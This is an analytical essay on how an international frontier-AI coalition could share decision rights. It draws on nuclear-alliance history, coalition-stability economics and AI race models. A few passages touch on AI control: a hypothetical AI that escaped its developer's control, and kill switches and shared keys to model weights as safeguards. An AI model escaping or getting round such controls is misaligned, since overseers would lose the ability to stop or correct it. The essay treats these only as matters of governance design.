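A junior party's influence depends as much on which decisions require its consent as on how many do. Britain's consent right covered only the use of the bomb, and the Americans asked for that consent after they had spent about $2 billion and the weapon was almost ready. A founder with a vote only on deployment would also face a finished system and a senior party impatient to use it. It would have a better chance of changing the decision before the training run began, while the United States was still waiting for its chips.

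## Does sharing authority weaken the leading party's credibility?

A consent right is worth having only if it can sometimes stop the senior party from doing what it wants. The right therefore makes the senior party less believable when it promises to take an action that needs consent, and more believable when it promises not to.

Both kinds of promise matter for frontier AI. A leading state might promise to act, such as by defending an ally's power grid against an AI-run cyberattack or cutting off chips to a country that breaks a treaty. It might also promise not to act, such as by not restarting training during an agreed pause or not using its lead to dominate its allies.

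### Promises to act and promises to refrain

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. People doubt a threat or promise when they expect its maker to prefer breaking it when the time comes to carry it out. They will believe it more if the maker has removed its other options or made them much worse for itself. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling's example for promises is a company's legal "right" to be sued, which helps the company borrow because lenders know they can take it to court if it doesn't repay.

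Giving a partner the right to consent makes a leader's promise to act less credible, because the leader can stay out of a crisis that looks too dangerous and blame the partner. The same right makes a promise to refrain more credible, because the leader can no longer change its mind alone.

The other side also has to know about the commitment. Britain's consent right under the Quebec Agreement was secret, so it could not have reassured anyone outside the two governments.

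Governments bind themselves less often than Schelling's examples suggest. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to help a victim of armed attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which could be very little. Leaders keep the option of staying out because fighting the wrong war is so damaging. Consent rights therefore reduce the credibility of a promise that was already uncertain.

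### What each extra consent costs

Suppose the leader wants to act and needs every junior partner to agree, and each agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The leader can then act 90% of the time with one partner, 81% with two, 66% with four, and 43% with eight (0.9⁸). To act 95% of the time with eight partners, the leader would need each of them to agree 99.4% of the time.

If the rule needs only five of the eight to agree, the leader succeeds far more often, 99.5% of the time, because it fails only if four or more partners refuse. MacAskill's main proposal uses this head count. On these numbers, the allies in his proposal could have a real say while barely weakening American credibility.

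But allies don't decide independently. They read the same intelligence, fear the same retaliation and watch how the others vote. Suppose one crisis in ten is hard, because the evidence is unclear or the enemy has threatened anyone who joins in, and each ally then has only a 30% chance of agreeing. In the other nine, each has about a 97% chance, so the average is still 90%.

| How the eight allies decide | All eight must agree | Five of eight must agree |
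|---|---|---|
| Independently, 90% each | 43% | 99.5% |
| Same average, but one crisis in ten is hard | 69% | 91% |
| In the hard crisis itself | Under 0.01% | 6% |

Unanimity works more often than before because the refusals now cluster in the same few crises, but the five-of-eight rule fails about 19 times as often. The 99.5% figure is a poor guide to the cases in which the promise matters most, because an adversary can wait for a hard crisis, or create one by threatening the allies one at a time, and would then face a response only 6% of the time.

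How much this damages deterrence depends on the stakes. An attacker that gains *G* if nobody responds and loses *L* if somebody does should hold back when the probability of a response is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is 19 times the gain, that threshold is 5%. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, used the same figure when he said that it took only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. A coalition with a 43% chance of nuclear retaliation should therefore still deter an attack. If its threat is a trade sanction that would cost the offender about as much as it gained by cheating, the threshold is about 50%, and 43% isn't enough.

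A leader's promise to refrain from something is believable when its allies are likely to refuse to let it break the promise. Suppose the United States has promised China a pause in training, is tempted to restart early, and needs five of its eight allies to agree. Each ally has a 10% chance of agreeing. If the allies decide independently, the United States gets at least five agreements about 0.04% of the time. If all eight always vote together, it gets them 10% of the time. Allies that share the leader's fear of China could easily vote together to break a promise to China, so the number of allies is a poor measure of how well they protect that promise.

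### Dual keys and the Multilateral Force

NATO has dealt with this problem for longer than any other alliance. In the late 1950s, as the Soviet Union became able to hit American cities, Europeans wondered if a president would risk New York to save Hamburg. They wanted to be surer that the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend them, and to be sure that it wouldn't start a nuclear war on their territory without asking them.

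Dual keys addressed the second worry. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, while Italy hosted 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. The host country's crews operated the missiles, but Americans kept custody of the warheads, as US law required. To fire a Thor, a British officer had to turn one key to start the launch and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch.

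Each of these missiles was less likely to be launched than one under sole American control. But the American threat as a whole can't have become much less credible, because the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that didn't need a foreign key. This is an attractive design for a joint AI project. The partners would share control over a system that could harm them, and the leader would keep enough capability outside the arrangement to honour its promises to defend them. The drawback is that the partners would have no veto over that outside capability.

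Turkey's key let it stop the Jupiter missiles from being fired but gave it no right to keep them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union, without asking the Turkish government, that he would take the missiles out of Turkey. An ally with a consent right over how a model is used could likewise have no say if the leader withdrew the model.

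The dual-key principle still applies to American bombs that allied aircraft would carry. The allied government and Washington must both approve any use, according to *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

The Multilateral Force was a much more ambitious attempt. American officials first proposed it in 1960, and by 1963 the plan was for several NATO countries to jointly own 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles and sail them with mixed crews. West Germany was the most eager European government and was ready to pay about 40% of the cost. An American destroyer sailed for 18 months with sailors from seven countries to show that mixed crews could work.

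Crewing the Multilateral Force's ships was easier than agreeing on a rule for firing their missiles, which the participants never did. If every participant had a veto, Moscow might doubt that the force would ever fire. If a majority could fire the missiles, Congress would have had to let foreigners use American warheads against a president's wishes, and the Soviet Union and many Europeans would have worried about West Germany's share of the decision. If the United States kept its veto, Europeans would be paying for ships that did nothing to reassure them that an American president would be willing to fire. American officials hinted that they might reconsider the veto if Europe ever united, which was unlikely to happen soon. In December 1964, President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join, and the project soon died.

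The Multilateral Force is a bad precedent for any joint AI project that puts off its voting rule. It had ships, money and a willing second partner, and its supporters could agree on almost everything except who would decide.

### Planning without a vote

Consultation was the arrangement that lasted. At a meeting in Athens in May 1962, NATO's members adopted guidelines under which the United States and Britain would consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time permitted. After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, NATO would reply in kind, with little chance of consulting first. In a full-scale conventional attack, there would probably be time to consult. In a smaller attack that NATO's conventional forces couldn't hold, the allies would be consulted before nuclear weapons were used.

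The Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in 1967, gave the allies a regular part in deciding how NATO might use nuclear weapons. Defence ministers discussed targets, types of weapon and when NATO might use them first. Guidelines from 1969 gave special weight to the views of countries where the weapons would land or be launched. The American president still decided whether to use American weapons. All NATO members except France now belong to the group.

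Under this arrangement, the leading party does not need its allies' consent, so a refusal cannot block action. The arrangement also makes the promise to act a little more believable, since an alliance that has practised and debated a decision in advance is less likely to fail to act. But the allies have no formal protection against a decision they strongly oppose. West Germany accepted this even though it would have been the battlefield, but it had few alternatives.

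It is hard to say how much credibility the group added. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member before or after 1967, and it had several good reasons not to. The group's long life shows that the allies found it useful, but this would be stronger evidence if they had turned down something better.

### South Korea and France

The United States has since given South Korea something similar. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea before any use of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build its own. The two countries set up a Nuclear Consultative Group that July. They plan together how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation, but the American president alone decides whether to carry one out.

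The group has survived changes of government in both countries. At its sixth meeting, in Seoul in June 2026, both sides agreed to keep developing its work, according to IANS's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026). The seventh was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026). Regular meetings are a modest achievement, but an ally that can repeat difficult questions to the same officials every six months is better placed than one that has to find those officials in an emergency.

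In a speech at a submarine base on 2 March 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced what he called forward deterrence (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). Allies may take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and temporarily host French strategic aircraft. Macron ruled out sharing the final decision to use nuclear weapons, or its planning or execution. France will also decide for itself what counts as a vital interest. It gives no guarantee in the strict sense, because Macron said a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear use and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

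Macron's reasons for keeping French nuclear weapons under French control are partly domestic. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) observes that doing so undercut nationalists who had warned of a surrender of sovereignty. An American president who offered allies a vote on frontier AI would face the same accusation.

Ten countries had joined by October: the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy declined, and France has not included the three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Франція залучає 10 європейських країн до посилення ядерного стримування Росії*, France deals with each partner separately and has set up no joint body to govern the weapons. Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’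 in Europe* that by July France had already sent a nuclear-capable Rafale temporarily to a German air base near Cologne.

The allies mostly get information and a closer connection to the French forces. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the Wall Street Journal that his country found it useful "to get information, to be involved". In return, the allies contribute to early warning and air defence, which France needs.

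France may add to deterrence because it can act alone. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would respond to an attack and a 30% chance that France, deciding independently, would. If either can respond without the other, the chance of some response is 72%. If each needs the other's consent, it is 18%. Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel made the same point when he called the French plan "another layer that the Russians will have to read". A promise to act therefore becomes more credible if a second power can act independently, but less credible if that power's consent is required. The reverse is true of a promise to refrain, because two powers that can act independently can each start a nuclear war.

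The French promise also depends on French politics. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the plan as valuable but argues that its success depends on continued American nuclear protection through NATO and on foundations that can withstand political change. France elects a new president in 2027, and nothing in the offer would stop Macron's successor from withdrawing it.

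### Whether weapons abroad make the promise stronger

Allies that can't have a vote might accept having nuclear weapons stationed nearby instead. Putting the weapons on an ally's soil is expensive and risky, so it should show that the leader is serious. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, tested this with data on nuclear deployments abroad from 1950 to 2000, comparing two kinds of signal. A public alliance ties the leader's hands because abandoning the ally later would be embarrassing and damaging, while a deployment is a sunk cost because the leader pays for it in advance, whether or not a war comes.

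*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014) is the researchers' own summary of their study of all 23 publicly known foreign deployments of nuclear weapons, which tested whether host countries were less likely to be attacked. It reports that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were much safer, and safer than those whose allies had only conventional forces. Stationing the weapons in the country made no statistically detectable difference beyond that. The researchers conclude that promises of protection worked as well as deployments, and that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe is particularly weak.

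This is encouraging for a leader who would rather sign a treaty than hand over equipment, but governments don't choose hosts at random. If the United States sent its weapons to the allies in most danger, and the weapons made those allies safer, the two effects could cancel out and the data would show no effect. The sample is also small, at 23 deployments, and attacks on countries under nuclear protection are rare. The study doesn't compare deployments that needed the host's consent with those that didn't, so it can't settle whether dual keys weakened a threat.

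Evidence about troops stationed abroad suggests a different conclusion. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the small American garrison in Berlin couldn't stop a Soviet attack but could die in one, which would bring the United States into the war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes the general claim that small forces deter. It argues that a substantial American force in the South kept North Korea from invading in 1949, and that the small force there in 1950 failed to prevent the invasion. *Being There*, a 2017 working paper by Gartzke and Kagotani, also treats lasting deployments on an ally's territory as a signal that the promise to defend the ally is credible.

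American data centres abroad are more like nuclear bombs stationed there than like troops. Troops can fight where they are stationed, but a bomb in Belgium adds little to what a submarine can do from the Atlantic. Similarly, a data centre in Virginia could serve German users as well as one in Germany, apart from some delay, and Washington could order the company to cut those users off in either case. The leverage that a host gets from a data centre is therefore little evidence of American resolve.

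### Delay in Kosovo and in the laboratory

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo shows how shared authority affects a decision that leaders have to make repeatedly. During the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia, governments in the 19-member alliance reviewed sensitive targets beforehand and objected to some of them. France resisted strikes on bridges in Belgrade, and other governments worried about attacking power stations and killing civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, said afterwards that he would have hit Belgrade's bridges, headquarters and power supply on the first night.

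If he was right that this would have ended the war sooner, the objections prolonged it. They also gave the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, some reason to hope that the alliance would split. But Milošević gave in that June while NATO was still bombing, and the 19 allied governments could threaten to continue the campaign because they could all defend it at home. Nobody can know how the war would have gone with fewer vetoes, so how much harm the delay did remains a matter of opinion.

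The United States planned missions by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles in a separate, American-only process, which the French defence ministry complained about after the war. As with the dual-key missiles, the leader protected its ability to act by keeping part of its force outside the shared arrangement. Allies' objections to particular targets also did less damage than a veto on the whole war would have, because planners could usually bomb something else.

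Delay is easier to measure in a laboratory. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment (2013), 48 Oxford students bargained in groups of three over £20, which shrank by 10% each time a proposal failed. The groups passed 87% of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70% under unanimity.

Some of that difference arises because three people agree less often than two. But the students also became more willing to refuse. When offered about 30% of the money, which standard theory predicted they would accept, 48% refused under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Students with a veto had less to lose by refusing because they could expect to be included in the next offer, while under majority rule they risked being left out. For more generous offers, the rule made no difference to how often students refused.

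The earlier calculation assumed that each ally had a 90% probability of agreeing under both rules. If holding a veto made allies bargain slightly harder and that probability fell to 85%, the leader's chance of getting all eight to agree would drop from 43% to 27%.

The experiment was small, and the paper cautions that its test of the difference in passage rates may overstate the significance. The students also couldn't talk to each other, whereas allies would. In a later experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, yet groups still talked longer under unanimity. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under either rule, and that unanimity added delay in both small and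 large groups.

Delay can be worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo, in which a majority may agree too early on how to divide something that would have grown if everyone had waited. Deploying a new model may be like this if another month of testing would make it much safer. Responding to a cyberattack on an ally is more like dividing the shrinking £20, because delay makes the outcome worse.

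### What carries over to AI

Some decisions about AI may have to be made within hours. The US government cut off Fable within three days of its release, and an AI that had escaped its developer's control might leave less time. Nuclear planners had even less, with perhaps half an hour between a missile's launch and its arrival, so they left the decision with one person. The Athens guidelines are a better model for AI because they matched the amount of consultation to the time available.

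A joint project could let the leading state withdraw a dangerous model immediately but require its partners' consent to keep the model offline after, say, seven days. Under this rule, Washington could still have acted on the Friday evening in June 2026, but it would have needed to persuade its allies with evidence to keep the model offline for the remaining 11 of the 18 days. The leading state's promise not to use a cut-off as a bargaining tool would become much more credible, without weakening its promise to act in an emergency.

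Members could also agree to let any one of them halt a system. This makes the promise to stop a dangerous run more credible, for the same reason that a second nuclear power makes retaliation more likely. If each of nine founders had an even chance of noticing a danger, at least one would notice it 99.8% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the founders would halt about one safe run in six. Both figures assume that the founders judge independently, and both would be much lower if all nine relied on the same test results from the same laboratory.

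The mixture of military and commercial uses is harder to deal with. A frontier model might write software for a bank and also help defend a military network, so a government voting on its release would have commercial as well as military reasons to refuse. An ally that refuses to let a nuclear bomb be used isn't protecting its own industry, but a French minister with a domestic AI developer to protect might exaggerate the safety concerns about a model. If several junior partners had such developers, their refusals would be correlated again.

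In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. If this worked, a coalition could set different rules for military and civilian AI. Members could leave the defence of allies to the leader, as NATO does with nuclear weapons, and vote on commercial release. The leader could also promise more credibly not to use its military AI against its allies, since they would have some way to tell which systems were military. But the same weights can run on either set of hardware, and today's companies have a strong commercial incentive to sell one model to everybody.

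Nuclear history is least helpful on continuous use. A nuclear launch is a single event that everybody would notice. A deployed model handles requests all day, while its developer keeps changing the safeguards, the tools it can use and the customers who have access. Suppose a coalition of eight partners voted on 100 such changes a year, and each partner independently agreed 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity would block about 57 of the changes. The five-of-eight rule would block about one every two years, but the coalition would still have to organise 100 votes a year.

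The partners would need general rules for managers to apply, as MacAskill's members would for releases. Kosovo is the closer comparison because it involved many decisions over 11 weeks, and the governments cared a great deal about a few kinds of target and very little about the rest. Members of an AI project could similarly demand a vote on giving a model access to an ally's critical infrastructure, or on removing the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and accept regular reports on everything else.

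A pause in training avoids most of these difficulties. Restarting is a separate decision that can usually wait a few weeks, and no customer loses a service while the partners discuss it. Requiring their consent to restart would make an American promise to pause considerably more believable, provided the consent right was public and the allies didn't all share Washington's reasons for wanting to restart. China would trust the pause more if Brazil or Singapore also had to consent, but Washington would have to accept that one of them might refuse even when the United States had good evidence of a secret Chinese project.

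## Does sharing authority hold a coalition together?

A promise that depends on nine governments lasts only as long as they stay together. Each government will compare what it gets inside the coalition with what it could get outside, and the better option can change after everyone has signed.

### Staying in and staying out

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues proposed this test for price-fixing cartels in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983). A cartel always welcomes new firms, because each member's profit rises as the cartel grows. An AI coalition might turn applicants away, so the condition on outsiders should cover only those the members would admit. China might gain a lot by joining an American-led project, but that wouldn't make the project unstable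 if the members refused to let it in.

In the paper's main example, the only stable cartel has three firms, whether the industry has four firms or 400. With ten firms, a cartel of three raises its members' profits by 2.3% compared with having no cartel. The seven outsiders gain 4.7%, because they get the same higher price without cutting their own output. The members stay because if one left, the price would fall and its gain would drop from 2.3% to 2.0%. A fourth firm stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 4.7% to 4.2%. All ten firms could gain 33% each by joining together, but any one of them could then leave and gain 57%.

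Treaties have the same problem. No third party can enforce an environmental treaty, and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. The standard result, according to the literature review *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), is that only two or three countries join without an additional incentive. Models with unequal countries can produce larger coalitions, but the additional members tend to contribute little.

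These results assume that a country that leaves expects the others to carry on without it. If its departure would end the agreement, it has much less reason to leave, and even a coalition of every country can be stable. In an AI project, the others could probably carry on without Canada but not without the United States, which unfortunately also has the best prospects outside the project.

An AI coalition's size should also depend on what it produces. If its members pause training and this makes a catastrophe less likely, they protect everyone, including countries that keep training. Countries are then just as tempted to let others pause as they are to let others cut emissions. But members can keep access to a model for themselves, so a coalition that offers access should hold together better than one that offers only restraint. This is a good reason to combine the two, as MacAskill does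 in proposing cheap access for countries that refrain from frontier training.

### Who pays

Even if every member stays, some may contribute far more than others. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If an alliance deters an enemy, it protects all its members, whoever paid for the weapons. Each ally therefore buys more protection only if its own benefit justifies the cost.

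Suppose a unit of protection costs 1. When the alliance already has *G* units, another is worth 60/*G* to the leader and 6/*G* to each of eight junior members. The leader will buy 60 units, stopping when another is worth exactly what it costs. Another unit is then worth only 0.1 to each junior member, so they buy none. The leader pays for everything, and the alliance still has too little protection, since the nine members together would benefit from buying up to 108 units. Olson and Zeckhauser found the expected pattern in NATO in 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

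Votes can ease this problem if countries have to pay for them. In the example, a junior member would start contributing if each unit it paid for also brought it influence worth 0.9. West Germany's eagerness to help pay for the Multilateral Force suggests that governments will pay a lot for a share in control. But votes given for free make the problem worse, because a country with a guaranteed veto has no reason to pay more for influence.

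Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that allies may contribute more when they are less united, because each then spends partly for its own purposes. The Dutch government would be more willing to pay for a data centre that it could use for Dutch purposes than for one in Virginia. But having that data centre would also make it easier for the Dutch to leave the coalition, so the contributions that are easiest to get may do the least to hold the members together.

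### Signing before the leader pulls away

The senior party's prospects matter most because it can usually do well alone. Suppose it expects a payoff of 60 from developing AGI by itself, while the junior parties together expect 5 if they stay outside a coalition. A coalition would produce 80, thanks to additional chips and researchers. A bargain is possible because the senior party needs at least 60, which leaves up to 20 for the junior parties, who would accept anything above 5. The coalition produces 15 more than the two sides' separate payoffs combined, and if they split that gain equally, the senior party gets 67.5 and the junior parties get 12.5.

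Now suppose a breakthrough means the leader can expect 78 alone, while the coalition is still worth 80. Giving the leader 78 would leave only 2 for the juniors, who can get 5 outside. No division satisfies both sides, so the bargain fails. It fails whenever the leader expects more than 75 alone.

The parties could still agree after the leader grows stronger if the coalition's value grows too. If the breakthrough also raised that value to 98, for example, the juniors would still be adding 20. Junior parties should therefore contribute things that become more valuable as AI improves. Chips may be a good example, because a better model can do more useful work on each chip. A fixed sum of money is worth less to a leader that has just become much richer.

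If the parties sign before the breakthrough, the leader can later gain 10.5 by leaving. Even if the juniors renegotiated and kept only 5, the leader would get 75 and still prefer to leave. Adjusting shares, as Intelsat did when its members' use of the satellites changed, therefore can't solve this. The penalty for leaving would have to be at least 3 for any new bargain to hold, and at least 10.5 for the original one to survive. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can enlarge a stable coalition. In an AI project, a leader that left might lose its investment or future chip deliveries.

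A leader might accept such a penalty while it was still unsure of its prospects. If it gave the breakthrough a 50% chance, it would expect 69 from going alone, and a binding agreement could still offer it more. Once it put the chance above 83%, no agreement would be possible. The juniors should therefore settle the terms early. But governments may not take AGI seriously enough to negotiate until it is close, and by then the leader may know that it is winning.

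*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides can have reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for winning a race are high, the bargain prevents one only if the gap between the two states falls within a middle range. A state that is almost level with the leader may prefer to try to win, and a leader that is far ahead may see little reason to share.

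The design of the agreement affects how much a member gains by leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which either of two blocs can leave the agreement and restart the race. The bloc that leaves first improves its chance of winning, but both lose the agreement's protection against catastrophe. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that gives the first to leave the smallest head start. A joint project with all its data centres in the United States would give the Americans a large one, because they could leave with the machines and most of the staff. Putting half the computing power abroad, as MacAskill suggests, would reduce that advantage.

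### What models of AI races add

A coalition also faces outside rivals, who may take more risks if they feel they are losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines this with a model of two states competing to use a technology that could harm both. The states learn more about the technology over time, partly by luck, and repeatedly choose whether to use it or wait. A more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

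If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, it won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it will cut corners on safety, but catching up would reduce the danger because it would no longer need to gamble. A coalition that combined American, Dutch and Japanese resources could therefore make competition with China safer by leaving China so far behind that cutting corners was pointless. It could also make competition more dangerous if China stayed close enough to gamble and became more afraid of losing.

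The model also helps explain why junior allies have so little leverage. In the paper's example of an American weapons project, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up. An ally that isn't very afraid of an American victory can't easily threaten to race.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state leads the other, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is. Both states may pause, both may race, or they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. The leader may also pause for fear of a catastrophe while the state behind takes the opportunity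 to race.

They find that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are almost level. This seems to conflict with the result that a very hostile rival becomes less dangerous when it catches up. The results may differ partly because Stafford and his co-authors let states wait and learn, while Roussel and colleagues make them choose once. Governments shouldn't rely on either model when deciding whether to help China catch up. The case for sharing the benefits is stronger, because Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks.

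In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points to annual growth, so both companies do better by slowing down if the overall danger is equivalent to more than a 5% annual chance of disaster.

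Coalition members might still race. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is high. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Coalition members therefore have a strong reason to see what models can do during internal use.

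These race models have only two players, so they can't show whether Germany would stay in a coalition after Japan left. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) includes more members, in a dispute where the United States presses Denmark over Greenland. In the theory, coercion can succeed when the two countries bargain alone, but NATO can prevent it if enough members are willing to enforce the rules. AI models then played 3,604 simulated games. They escalated in 22.2% of games in the comparison condition but only 16.1% when Russia appeared as a spoiler, the opposite of the predicted effect. This might mean that an outside threat brings allies together. It might also be because the AI models were trained on a lot of text about NATO and didn't have to answer to voters or risk soldiers' lives.

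An AI coalition may need a critical mass of members to be effective. If four allies must withhold chips to restrain the United States and only three are willing, each of the three may decide that its sacrifice would achieve nothing. A promise to act together can fix this if the allies believe one another.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Members can also leave because they fear what the coalition will do, even if they expect to profit from it. Glenn Snyder described two such fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984): abandonment, where a partner might leave or fail to help, and entrapment, where a partner might drag an ally into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk often increases the other. For example, a country that promises its partner unconditional support is less likely to lose the partner but more likely to end up in the partner's war. The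 problem is especially difficult in an alliance of unequal members. *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in a Shifting Global Order* (Ryu, 2025) considers this case for South Korea.

The June 2026 cut-off was a mild case of abandonment. Entrapment could mean that the United States used a shared model for a cyberattack on China, and China retaliated against the Dutch data centre that ran it. The Dutch could prevent this with a consent right over military use, but they would need a separate consent right to keep a model that Washington wanted to withdraw. An ally should therefore decide which danger worries it more before it bargains for votes.

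Sharing decisions also affects the leader's fears. Washington would have more reason to fear abandonment if its allies could refuse to let it use a shared model in a crisis. A veto of its own would give it less reason to fear entrapment, because it could stop an ally from using the model to provoke a neighbour.

The leader may also prefer a more independent ally to a more expensive commitment. Kim and Huffmon (2025) tested this with voters in South Carolina. Telling them that protecting South Korea had become more costly increased their support for South Korea getting its own nuclear weapons, but didn't affect their support for withdrawing American protection immediately. In a second experiment, information about direct threats to American security also increased support for South Korean nuclear weapons. The result suggests that Washington might sometimes welcome an ally's own frontier AI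 as a way to reduce its burdens, although the experiments tested voters in one state, not the US government.

In *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, Sukin (2020) argues that a believable American guarantee can increase, rather than reduce, South Koreans' interest in nuclear weapons of their own, because people may fear that their protector will use its weapons unnecessarily. She ran survey experiments in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. In a later summary, *Yongusil 103* (2021), she reports that 58% of respondents in the 2019 control group supported a South Korean bomb, compared with 71% of those told that the United States would be very likely to respond to a North Korean nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons.

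The respondents' support for nuclear weapons seems to have been sincere. When Sukin told supporters that sanctions would certainly follow, 72% still supported getting the weapons. A majority of respondents thought that the United States would bring South Korea into an avoidable conflict, and one gave "to contain the United States" as a reason for wanting nuclear weapons. The effect was stronger among people who opposed using nuclear weapons, which fits well with Sukin's explanation that respondents wanted control over the decision and a stronger American promise didn't give it to them.

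Other evidence points more to fear of abandonment. *Kim's Nukes, Yoon's Qualms*, which draws on expert interviews and polls, finds that this fear drives South Korean interest in nuclear weapons, and recommends strengthening the Nuclear Consultative Group. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* finds that only 34% of South Korean foreign-policy thinkers wanted their government to consider the nuclear option, and predicts that support would rise sharply if American promises became less credible. These thinkers are closer to the decision than Sukin's respondents, so her results don't show that a believable guarantee would push the South Korean government itself towards nuclear weapons.

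As Sukin points out, the two fears can exist in the same country, and both can lead people to want their own weapons. A firmer American promise of access to AI may therefore not be enough to keep allies from building their own models. The promise would be welcome to people who fear another cut-off, but those who fear what Washington will do with the technology would want a veto over its use, and a veto makes the American promise to act less certain for everyone else. Consultation is a compromise, but it would satisfy people who want a veto only if officials sometimes changed their plans because of it.

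### Exercises with officials

Tabletop exercises let people try out such conflicts before they happen. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as their country's cabinet and responded to criminals using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The sessions are useful practice for governments responding to an AI crisis, but the three countries played separately, so no team had to persuade real officials from another country.

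The American exercises have a similar limit. In the Day After AGI series, players take the roles of senior US officials and recommend a response to the president. They can discuss what Japan might want, but no one represents Japan in the game to reject their plan or offer a different one. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, used this format for a scenario called Two Moonshots. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

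A better test of a coalition would give each country its own team, secret instructions and the right to leave. Halfway through, the organisers could tell only the American team that it had made a breakthrough, as in the example where America's solo prospect rises from 60 to 78. The other teams would have to decide whether to believe American assurances that nothing had changed. The organisers should run the same scenario with consent rights for the allies in some games and only consultation in others.

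Such games would be good at finding missing rules. If the Dutch team left and nobody knew who owned the chips in Amsterdam, the drafters of a real treaty could add a clause on ownership. The games would be much worse at predicting how often coalitions break up. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that most wargames billed as analytic have too few runs and controls, and that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure. If a coalition collapsed in three games out of ten, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even if the players behaved exactly as their governments would.

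## Can joint authority be enforced against the party that holds the machines?

Suppose eight allies vote to stop a training run in Virginia and the United States wants it to continue. American engineers operate the chips and American guards control access to the building, so the allies cannot stop the run themselves, even if they are right about the treaty.

Forethought's draft treaty for MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would make the other members' position worse. It treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with its 52% stake, could veto any enforcement against itself. The members could remove this veto by barring a country from voting on its own violations, but they would still need a way to carry out the decision.

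MacAskill's main proposal has three safeguards: a shared key to the weights, kill switches, and data centres spread among the founders. The key and the switches are included in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The draft treaty omits both the key and the switches.

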